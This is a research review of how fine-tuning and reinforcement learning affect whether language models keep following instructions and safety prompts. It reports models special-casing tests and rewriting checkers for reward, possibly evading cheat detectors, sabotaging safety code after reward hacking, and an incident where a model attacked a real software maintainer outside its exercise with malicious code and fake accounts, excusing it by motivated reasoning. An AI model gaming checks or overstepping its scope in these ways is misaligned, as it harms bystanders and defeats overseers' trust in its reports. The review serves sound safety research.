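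### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Harmless training data can also weaken the effect of a safety prompt. Customer questions or maths problems contain nothing to refuse, so if every example starts with the safety prompt, the model trains only on cases where a helpful answer follows it.

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat models on school maths problems. They then sent the models 400 direct harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4 gave the worst of five harm ratings.

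| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt at test | Llama 2 7B, harmful | Llama 2 7B, maths | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not fine-tuned | No | 2.75% | 20.3% | 27.25% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0% | 6.5% | 0.75% |
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.4% | 22.75% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.0% | 4.50% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.6% | 36.25% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.5% | 27.00% |

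Keeping training and test prompts the same, as is usually advised, gave Llama the worst safety result in the table. The last two rows show that after Llama had trained with the safety prompt, adding that prompt at test time raised the harmful share from 6.83% to 18.08%. The prompt now made the model more compliant, so the model had not learned to ignore it. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt still lowered the harmful share, but only by about 9 points, compared with more than 26 before fine-tuning.

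Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards, which they call Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. Llama's maths accuracy was 3.5 points lower with this method than with the prompt used throughout. The method also worked with a general instruction dataset, where the share of harmful responses was 2.5% instead of 21.5%, though each figure comes from a single run. Training with one safety prompt and testing with a differently worded one did not solve the problem, which fits the later finding that similar prompts can act as triggers.

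Another option is to add examples of refusals to the training data. With 2,483 of them, the share of harmful answers to direct requests fell to 2.5%, even when the safety prompt was used in both training and testing. But these examples resembled the test requests. On 100 harmful requests that began like maths problems, the same model still gave harmful answers 12% of the time. When the safety prompt was left out of training, the rate on these requests was 4% with the extra refusals and 5% without them.

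Wichers and colleagues later used Pure Tuning, Safe Testing as a baseline for inoculation. It did worse in their experiments, and every inoculation prompt beat it in the hard-coding test. But their data directly taught the bad behaviour, whereas Lyu and colleagues wanted to keep harmless data from eroding existing safety training. Wichers and colleagues also put the safety instruction in the user's message instead of the system prompt. The comparison suggests that adding a safety prompt after training can't undo bad behaviour taught by the data, but it is weaker evidence about harmless fine-tuning.

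Leaving out the safety prompt during fine-tuning works only if the new compliance does not spread to prompts absent from training. The flag experiments suggest that this assumption is less safe at high learning rates. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama at a learning rate of 0.0001, while the rates that most readily broke the flags were at least five times higher. Because the models and training methods differ, a developer should test for this spread rather than treat these rates as a threshold.

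### Training on many different system prompts

Training data with varied system prompts can show the model how its replies should change with the prompt. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,850 system prompts from public chat assistants and generated about ten user messages for each, half that fit the system prompt and half that conflict with it. In one example, the system prompt describes a duck that may answer only with quacks and actions, and the user commands it to speak English. The user's message alone suggests a reply in English, so the model has to use the system prompt to predict the right reply.

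They mixed this material with other varied data and compared the mixture with an equal amount of ordinary chat data that had generic system prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on the mixture brought consistent but modest gains. Much larger gains came from adding direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In about a third of these pairs, the worse answer followed a different system prompt, which showed the model the mistake it should avoid.

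General ability doesn't guarantee that a model will follow its system prompt. A chat model has no built-in rule that gives the system prompt priority, so it has to learn this from examples. Mu and colleagues found that models which follow a constraint in the user's message don't always follow the same constraint in the system prompt. Their best version of Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, beat the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on all their tests. R1's published format puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation without marking it as such, which Mu and colleagues take as a sign that its developer gave system prompts low priority.

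The training also has drawbacks. Stronger models had to write the user messages and the good answers, and the gains were uneven. On tasks where hidden text was meant to hijack an assistant with access to tools, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 fell from 4.2% to 0.9% after supervised fine-tuning and to zero after DPO. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 25% to 32% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 28% after DPO, although the margins of error overlap. The trained model still did poorly with lists of banned words and in conversations where it had already answered many unrelated requests.

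### Instructions that fade during a conversation

A model that has learned in fine-tuning to ignore the system prompt should do so from its first reply. If it obeys the prompt at first and drifts from it later, the cause is probably different. A developer can distinguish these cases by running the same swap test on the first turn and again after a long conversation.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* offers an explanation for the drift. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 30-token prompt would receive 3% of it once the conversation reached 1,000 tokens. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so the paper measured how the prompt's influence fades by placing the same text after two different prompts and comparing the model's internal states at each point. The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt.

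In the last layer of a small Pythia model, α was 0.36 before training and 0.66 after pretraining. When the text becomes ten times longer, the difference therefore falls to about 44% of its earlier size in the untrained model and 22% in the trained one. Training speeds up the fading by weakening an indirect route, in which later tokens pass on information from the prompt. In this model, that happened within about the first billion tokens of pretraining. So the fading does not come from a redundant safety prompt in the fine-tuning data, and changing those data may not prevent it.

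Extra attention to the prompt can help. In the experiment with a small Qwen model, it raised the share of French-only samples from 31% to 94%. It also made models more likely to repeat the instruction in their answers. The measurements of fading used human-written text, whereas in a real conversation the model's own replies can preserve an instruction. For example, a model that has already written a page of French is more likely to continue in French.

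Conversations with changing rules show a similar decline. In *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), simulated users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as a word limit. Llama-3.1-8B followed 88.7% of the current rules on the first turn and 65.3% on the eighth. Fading may not explain the whole drop, because the first turn had only one or two rules and later turns had up to three, sometimes after several changes.

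Varshney and Yadav also counted how often the model kept following rules that the user had withdrawn. For a safety flag, the equivalent would be an assistant that stays permissive after the operator has switched the flag back to "strict".

| Llama-3.1-8B | Current rules kept | Withdrawn rules still followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 79.5% | 11.0% |
| No training, with a list of current rules on every turn | 89.0% | 8.4% |
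| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.7% | 25.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and then DPO | 90.4% | 4.2% |

Repeating the current rules helps without any training, but the application has to keep an accurate list. The supervised model learned to write such a list before each answer, and the list was exactly right on 92% of turns, including which rules had been withdrawn. Despite this accuracy, it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as the untrained model.

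The DPO stage used the model's own mistakes as the rejected answers, mainly replies that followed a withdrawn rule. Pairs that only contrasted following and breaking current rules made the problem worse, so the rejected answers had to show the specific error. The full training lowered scores on some other instruction-following tests. Averaging the new weights with the original ones reversed that drop, but also removed the improvement on withdrawn rules.

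## Keeping instructions effective when reinforcement learning rewards breaking them

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can write the right answer for each instruction, and training makes that answer more likely. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts without giving it a right answer. An instruction can affect what the model learns by changing the score, if the scorer checks whether the model obeyed. It can also change the attempts, because a model that mostly obeys rarely produces a violation for training to strengthen.

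A model doesn't learn to follow an instruction if obeying and disobeying score the same in training, and it learns to act against the instruction if disobeying scores higher.

### The price of obedience

Suppose a model is learning to write programs, and every prompt includes an instruction not to special-case the tests, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. The scorer runs the tests but doesn't check for special-casing. A special-cased program scores 1.0, while a program that follows the instruction scores 0.6 on average, so the model scores an average of 0.4 less per attempt when it obeys.

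GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If 10% of the answers are special-cased and score 1.0, while the honest ones average 0.6, the group's average is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. The special-cased answers are then 0.36 above the average and the honest ones are, on average, 0.04 below it. The update therefore makes special-casing more likely, even though every prompt forbids it.

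More generally, if a share h of the answers are special-cased, the push towards special-casing is proportional to 0.4 × h(1 − h). It is about 25 times weaker at h = 1% than at h = 50%, and zero if the model never special-cases. An instruction can therefore protect a model for a while by keeping violations rare. With groups of 16 answers, a violation rate of 5% puts at least one violation in 56% of groups, while a rate of 0.1% puts one in only 1.6%. The other groups contain no high-scoring violation to learn from. But each violation that occurs makes the next more likely, so the protection can weaken.

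Because the prompt is constant, the model could learn to special-case under every prompt, which is neglect by the definition used here, or only under prompts like this one. If the developer instead mixes prompts that forbid special-casing with prompts that permit it, but scores responses the same way under both, special-casing scores higher under both. A model that learns this will special-case whichever prompt it is given, so it will have learned neglect.

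### Catching some of the violations

A scorer that catches only some violations can still change the result. If it detects half of the special-cased programs and scores them zero, special-casing averages 0.5, so honest programs score higher on average.

| Violations detected | Honest programs wrongly flagged | Average for special-casing | Average for honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
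| 40% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.48 |

False alarms can undo the benefit of detection, as in the last row. Harder problems also need a higher detection rate. Without false alarms, the rate must exceed one minus the average reward of honest programs, so it must be above 10% on problems where they average 0.9 and above 90% where they average 0.1. A detector that is good enough on average can therefore still let cheating earn more reward than honest programs on the hardest problems.

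The table also assumes the scorer catches violations at random. If it always catches one kind of special-casing and never another, the second kind still scores 1.0. Training will make that kind more common, and the overall detection rate will fall.

Experiments with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fit this picture fairly well. The model trained on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. It used the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of answers before training, and used it successfully in about 79% after 200 steps. The prompts didn't forbid this, so the experiments tested the scoring rather than an instruction. Penalising every detected case kept the rate near zero when detection was perfect. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, the rate averaged 15% because one run learned to cheat. A language model acting as judge caught 85 to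 95% of the cheating and gave some protection, but it raised so many false alarms that the Qwen3 model learned noticeably less programming. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. The model may have been learning to evade detection, but there were too few runs to tell.

### Forbidding the cheat in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) tests what happens when the prompt forbids a cheat that the training score still rewards. The task is a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a file containing the program that checks it, and returns edited versions of both. The score depends mainly on whether the check passes, so the model can score well by rewriting the check to accept anything. A separate calculation,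 which training doesn't use, records whether the model solved the puzzle.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning was their only training on the task. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the resistant models supervised training on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated, before applying reinforcement learning. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. One would expect this if reinforcement learning's push toward violations depends on how often they occur, since the few cheating examples gave it some violations to amplify.

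They used this model to compare remedies, including two prohibitions. In the milder one, they told it not to modify the test file and to use legitimate arithmetic. In the stricter one, they wrote "MUST NOT" in capitals and warned that any trick would invalidate the solution.

| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles really solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milder prohibition | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Stricter prohibition | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
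| Penalty for detected cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating examples before supervised training | Near zero throughout | About 78% |

Cheating did not grow under either prohibition, although the simple reward argument predicts that it would, because it still earned full reward. The prohibitions suppressed cheating faster than the penalties did. The most likely explanation is that the prohibitions made cheating too rare for training to reinforce.

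The stricter prohibition still failed, although a developer who tracked only the cheating rate would have thought it worked. An answer can pass the check only by solving the puzzle or by cheating, so if the model solved nothing and cheated less than 20% of the time, more than 80% of its answers must have failed even the flawed check. Khalifa and colleagues call this a collapse, and its cause is unclear.

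The penalties worked better than the average scores alone would suggest. With a penalty of 0.25, a cheating answer still scores 0.75, so answering honestly scores higher on average only once the model solves more than three quarters of the puzzles. Larger penalties worked better. Their effect also carried over to ordinary programming tests, where the share of passing solutions that exploited the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. Applying the penalties required only a program that detected changes to the files, which is much easier than detecting most violations of a safety instruction.

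### Inoculation when the model writes its own data

In supervised training, inoculation prompting changes only how the model learns from bad answers that already exist, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers after reading the prompt, so an invitation to cheat produces more cheating. In Countdown-Code, models cheated nearly 100% of the time while the inoculation prompt was present. Cheating almost disappeared when Khalifa and colleagues removed the prompt at test time, but the share of puzzles the models actually solved had dropped early in training and recovered only partly. When a model cheats on nearly every attempt, there are few honest solutions for training to reinforce.

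A developer might accept that drawback to prevent something worse. Khalifa and colleagues recount that Claude models that learned to cheat on programming tasks later sabotaged safety-related code and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used training environments from Anthropic's production work. Inoculation reduced the spread from cheating to this broader misbehaviour, a more limited aim than stopping the model from learning to cheat. Anthropic has since kept the method as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes.

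Africa and Holmes also say that inoculation only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning. In the Qwen3 programming experiments, the protection varied across inoculation prompts and training runs. In some runs the model rarely cheated once the prompt was removed, while in others it had learned the cheat almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance most.

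### Recontextualization

Recontextualization avoids inviting the model to cheat while it writes. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, use two prompts for each answer:

1. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, such as "You should always write a general solution and never hard code test cases."
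2. The usual scorer, with all its flaws, scores the answers.
3. The developer replaces the prompt with one that permits or requests the bad behaviour, then updates the model as if it had written the answers under that prompt.

The reasoning resembles that behind inoculation. Suppose the model cheats 5% of the time under the discouraging prompt and 80% of the time under the permissive one. In a simple choice between cheating and honesty, training pushes the model toward an answer with a strength of one minus that answer's probability. Without the swap, a cheating answer gets a push of 0.95 and an honest one 0.05. With the swap, the model trains on the same answers under the permissive prompt, so a cheating answer gets 0.20 and an honest one 0.80. The few cheating answers therefore change the model little, while the honest ones train it to stay honest even when the prompt permits cheating.

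| Setting | What the score wrongly rewards | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat answers by GPT-4.1-mini | Meeting a crude criterion, such as keywords or length | Less gaming than before training, whereas ordinary training increased it |
| Programs by GPT-4.1-mini | Passing three tests, one of which is wrong | Less special-casing, with the best results from a "never hard code" prompt followed by a "do anything to pass" prompt |
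| Programs with a replaceable checking function | Overwriting the function | The model did not learn to overwrite it |
| Chat training of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model | Flattering the user | Less flattery, with answers about as good as after ordinary training |

The chat experiment directly tested a constant prohibition. Using the same prompt when the model wrote responses and when it was updated on them increased gaming, even when the prompt discouraged it. This result supports the reward argument more clearly than Countdown-Code does. Reversing the order, by requesting bad behaviour while the model wrote responses and removing the request before the update, strongly induced misbehaviour. Training prompts unrelated to the behaviour didn't help.

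In the first two settings and the last, the developer sampled many answers, kept those with the best scores and fine-tuned the model on them, which is gentler than full reinforcement learning. An early experiment with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, was less convincing. A Llama model learned to write emails while a lie detector caught 70% of lies, and the score favoured lies that escaped detection. Recontextualization reduced lying, but random replacement prompts worked about as well. GRPO excludes updates when an answer's probability has changed too much since the model wrote it, and swapping the prompt caused many updates to be excluded. Much of the benefit therefore came from the model changing less. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the rate of lying fell from 11.2% to 4.4% with ordinary training and to 6.0% with recontextualization, so recontextualization added nothing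 when the score was more reliable.

Recontextualization could also teach a model to ignore prompts, because it trains the model on honest answers to prompts such as "lie to the user". In the flattery experiment, the developers measured instruction following with IFEval, which checks precise requirements such as a word count, and general answer quality with AlpacaEval.

| Prompt during writing, then during the update | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
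| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Neutral, then neutral | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Against flattery, then neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Against flattery, then for flattery | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Neutral, then for flattery | 55.5 | 29.3 |

The swap lowered IFEval scores by about two points, on top of the 2.5 points lost to ordinary training. The drop is small, but these runs were short, and a longer run might train the model to disregard its prompt more thoroughly. Models trained this way are also harder to get to misbehave on request. Most developers would welcome that, but it could hinder someone who wants the model to look for loopholes in a new training environment. Because the method deliberately trains the model to partly neglect permissive instructions, a developer who uses it should then run a swap test on legitimate instructions, including permissive ones the model ought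 to obey.

### Training for reasoning

Many developers use reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, with a score that depends only on the final answer and not on whether the model followed instructions about, say, length or language. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that adds checkable instructions of this kind to maths problems. Models trained for reasoning, whether by reinforcement learning or by imitating long worked solutions, often followed the instructions less well, especially when they wrote longer responses. Simple interventions restored some of the models' ability to follow instructions but reduced their accuracy on the maths.

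This could happen because the score doesn't depend on whether the model follows the instruction, or because the instruction's influence fades over a long text. The two explanations call for different remedies. Models trained by imitation also show the effect, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause.

Other results from the same year suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken the effect of instructions. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning significantly improved instruction-following when the score included compliance. Even ordinary training on a flawed score raised GPT-4.1-mini's instruction-following in the recontextualization experiments. A developer who wants a reasoning model to keep following instructions can therefore add instructions to some of the training problems and score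 compliance along with the answer.

### An agent that attacked a real project

During a hacking exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a person who had no part in the exercise, and it kept doing so in replays that identified the target as a real person. This could easily be taken for learned neglect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was on, the model's cyber safeguards were off, and the model acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*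 (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's earlier transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and made up to 16 edits to it, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns. In a separate branch, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

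After about four edits, the model answered more than half the time that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate didn't change. Even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample.

But the edits only stated facts and didn't tell the model what to do. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model went from attacking in every sample to attacking in 3 of 25 (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%). Three attacks after an explicit prohibition are alarming, but such a large drop means that the model's behaviour depended heavily on the instruction. Instead of using a summary, a developer would usually put such a rule in the system prompt, and it might have more or less influence there.

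The facts also changed the model's answers to direct questions, so the model seems to have taken them in and acted against them. In its reasoning during the task, it often made an excuse for doing so. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an artificial persona because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated.

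The original run is even weaker evidence that models ignore instructions, because the testers hadn't told the model to avoid social engineering. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A configuration error also left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

A larger test came closer to measuring whether models respect a stated limit. It placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a specified target, and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to anyone else. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as failing to create an account, so the limit may have had less effect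 than the remaining 40% of samples suggests. The comparison between models is also uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools were returning invented results, and the newer Anthropic models more often suspected a test of their alignment.

None of these experiments shows what the models learned in training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing tasks, which would fit the reward argument, but they call their evidence indirect and did not have details of the training. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic's own replay found an attack rate of 83% for Mythos 5 and 0 to 13% for three other models, but these models differ in many ways besides their rewards. To show that a model learned to neglect the prohibition, Anthropic would need to run the same replay on checkpoints from before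 and after reinforcement learning, with and without the prohibition, and find that the prohibition's effect had shrunk. Training a second model on the same tasks, with violations scored zero, would show whether the reward was responsible.

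## Using labels that describe the quality of text or of oversight

Some developers train a model on both good and bad text, label each piece accordingly, and request good text at test time. They hope the model will learn facts and language from the bad text without imitating it. This requires the model to use the labels, because one that ignores them will produce good and bad text in roughly the proportions of its training data, whichever kind the developer requests.

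### Good and bad tags in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues introduced the safety version of this plan, which they call conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). An automatic scorer rated each sentence of the training text, or each line of code. Those that scored above a threshold got a "good" tag in front, and the rest got a "bad" tag. A small, 124-million-parameter model then trained on 3.32 billion tokens of this text by ordinary next-word prediction. At test time, its prompt began with the good tag.

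Here the scorer computes the tag c from the sentence y, so y determines c. The redundancy bound then becomes an equality, I(y; c | x) = H(c | x), which means the tag saves exactly as many bits as there are in the uncertainty about c given the preceding text x. For offensive language, only about the safest 5% of sentences counted as good, so the tag could save at most 0.29 bits per sentence, and less where the earlier sentences made the tag easier to predict.

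The average toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is offensive, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. When given the bad tag, the models tended to write toxic text, so they were using the tag.

Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language benchmarks, though not on programming problems. Discarding low-scoring documents was a strong alternative, but it reduced general ability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks. Tagging from the start also worked better than tagging late. On a test of leaking personal information, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags in only the last tenth. An automated attacker needed ten rounds to push the model tagged throughout to the score that a late-tagged model reached after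 one. But the attacks became more effective with every round, whatever the training method.

### Later work on tagged pretraining

A label can also name the source of a text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting the address en.wikipedia.org at the start of a prompt made the output less toxic, even for a model trained without source labels. The effect was larger for a model trained with them.

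Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scattered a marker for potentially unsafe content through the harmful passages in a 1.7-billion-parameter model's training text. At test time, the decoding method checks how likely the marker is to come next after each candidate continuation, and drops the half for which it is most likely. The model doesn't receive the marker as an input, so the method relies on the model's ability to predict the marker, which is a different skill from obeying it.

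They measured how often harmful requests succeeded after the model had been fine-tuned on harmless maths problems, which tends to erode safety training.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rewritten with explanations of its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
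| The full method, with markers | about 8% |

In the second row, removing bad material from the data made the model easier to attack, which supports keeping it in. When Maini and colleagues added the markers only in later fine-tuning, to a model with ordinary pretraining, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time. If that model also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the lessons, the markers account for only part of the gap.

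In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave their three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, a vocabulary of 844 labels, rather than two tags, for the content of the next stretch of text. They derived the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. A separate network reads the labels, and the network that writes the text can draw on that network but can't change it. They also spliced the training documents so that earlier text revealed less about what came next, which raises H(c | x) and therefore the benefit of reading the labels.

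In Castillo and colleagues' main test, the developer asked for a concept to appear in the answers and an attacker added text to the request to remove it. The most informative comparison is with a Pythia model of similar size, fine-tuned to follow the same kind of request in its prompt. Against attacks written in ordinary words, Mancelle-3B kept 88 to 92% of its original score for expressing the concept and the Pythia model kept 85%. Against attacks that optimised the numerical inputs directly, Mancelle-3B kept 81% and the Pythia model at most 42%. Mancelle-3B did slightly worse on general knowledge, and attacks on its internal activity weakened it about as much as they weakened other models. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining. The tests covered concepts in general, so it is still unclear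 how well such a channel would carry a safety rule.

### Asking for a high score

Some game and robot models use a numerical version of the same method, with a target score as the label. In training, the label is the return, the total score that the episode went on to achieve. At test time, the developer asks for a high return. The Decision Transformer is the best-known example.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model does if it learns perfectly. In state s, with a requested return g, it chooses action a with a probability proportional to

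(how often the data choose a in s) × (how often a then led to g)

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while another gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The training data contain both equally often. If the developer asks for a reward of 1, the model always takes the second action, because only that action has ever led to 1, and it gets 0.1 on average. The model does badly even though it uses the label perfectly, because the label reflects luck as well as skill.

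Asking for 0.9 fixes this example, but sometimes no request works. Suppose the good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, the bad action gives 1 with probability 0.1, and both give 0 otherwise. If the good action is chosen only 10% of the time in the data, successes come equally often from both actions (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1). A model asked for 1 then picks each action half the time and gets an average reward of 0.5, when always picking the good action would give 0.9.

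Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here ε is the chance that an action has an unexpected result, α is the share of training episodes that achieve the requested return, and H is the number of steps. The requested return must also be reduced by each reward the model collects. If nothing is random and the requested return occurs in the data, the shortfall is zero. But the guarantee weakens quickly. With ten steps, one unexpected result per thousand actions and 1% of episodes achieving the requested return, the limit on the shortfall is 10.2, more than the largest possible return of 10.

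Coverage can fail even without randomness. In one of their examples, the returns that would make the model prefer the better first action occur in fewer than one episode in 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion. They saw a milder form of this failure in a simulation where a point had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties. The training episodes were random walks, which hardly ever ended with a positive total reward, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the models did well.

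*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a request above anything in the data an extrapolation request, and points out that the training objective doesn't constrain what the model does with it. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that the standard model's actual return doesn't match its target even for ordinary requests.

The problem in the lucky-action example also occurs with text. A "good" tag means that a scorer rated the text highly, so the tag also covers any bad text that the scorer mistakenly rated highly. A model that follows the tag perfectly will reproduce both the good text and the misrated bad text.

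### Warnings that did not work as labels

Plain warnings in the training text can fail badly as labels. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of insecure and clean code, then asked it for programs such as database queries.

| What the fine-tuning data said about insecure code | Answers with insecure code |
| --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
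| Presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Described in prose, without code | 33.3% |
| Mentioned in stories or news | 23.3% |
| Nothing, with extra secure examples | 10.0% |

The warnings gave almost no protection. The percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per condition. If so, the difference between the second and third rows could be anything from about −14 to +27 points, but the warned model's percentage is still far above the untrained model's.

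Enkhbayar argues that the model learns what tends to follow a phrase, not why somebody wrote it. In the data, insecure code follows "DO NOT USE", so the model learned to write the two together. Every answer from the warned model included the warning. Enkhbayar also found that one internal feature of a Gemma model responded strongly to insecure code, with or without a warning, and weakly to secure code. This feature evidence is weaker support, because both kinds of text contain insecure code and we would expect them to share features.

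The copied warnings suggest that the model hadn't ignored the label but had learned to link it with the code, and then produced both. Training covered the warning as well as the code, so it made the model more likely to write the two together. Korbak and colleagues' models learned a similar link between bad tags and bad text, but the developer chose the tag at test time. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that, for the toxicity tests, the model was also blocked from writing new tags during sampling. Enkhbayar's test prompts contained no label, so the model could supply the wrong one. Instructions to be secure had no effect, but they had never served as labels in the training data. A closer test of the plan would label the clean code too, prompt the model with that label, and stop it from writing the warning.

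*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure with facts in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. After fine-tuning on documents that flagged a claim as false, the models treated the claim as true. The same happened when the claim was labelled as fiction, and fine-tuning on chat transcripts flagged as malicious could teach the malicious behaviour. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions in which the model treats the claim as true. A model can learn that the claim is false, but further training tends to undo this. This looks more like real neglect than Enkhbayar's result does, because the model retains the claim without the qualifier.

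A small 2026 experiment applied the idea to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. One researcher trained a Qwen3 model on documents about particular programming cheats, either unaltered or with warnings at the start and end that called the documents false. Both versions made the model mention the cheats more often when asked about reward hacking. This doesn't show that the warnings failed, because a reader who believed them would also know about the cheats. Both models then cheated at similar rates in reinforcement learning on flawed programming problems, while a model trained without the documents didn't. But they mostly hard-coded the expected answers, which wasn't one of the cheats in the documents. The result fits Enkhbayar's but adds little to it, because each group had only two runs and results varied widely between runs.

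### Labels that describe the evaluator

Evaluation-Conditioned Training, which Harris and colleagues published in August 2026, uses labels that describe the evaluator instead of the text, and names a better evaluator at deployment. The method is meant to help when evaluators are fooled, because the model can attribute errors in its feedback to the evaluator named in the label.

Their first experiment used political writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers under four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and gave weaker answers to prompts from the side the profile opposed. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,300 of these answers, with the correct profile as a label, with no label, or with shuffled labels as a control. At test time the label was "UNBIASED", which never appeared in training. The model answered 1,350 pairs of requests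 from opposite political sides, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether it had treated both sides alike.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning and tested whether a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model would agree with a user's wrong answer to a one-digit addition problem. A label gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, which ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was 0% in the test.

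| Measure | No label | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before this training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even-handed pairs | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Refusals of political requests | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| Wrong agreement with the user | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on the additions | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Correct labels worked clearly better than shuffled ones in both experiments, so the benefit came from the labels' content and not from the extra text. Harris and colleagues point out that the political result may be biased, because closely related models wrote the training answers and judged the results.

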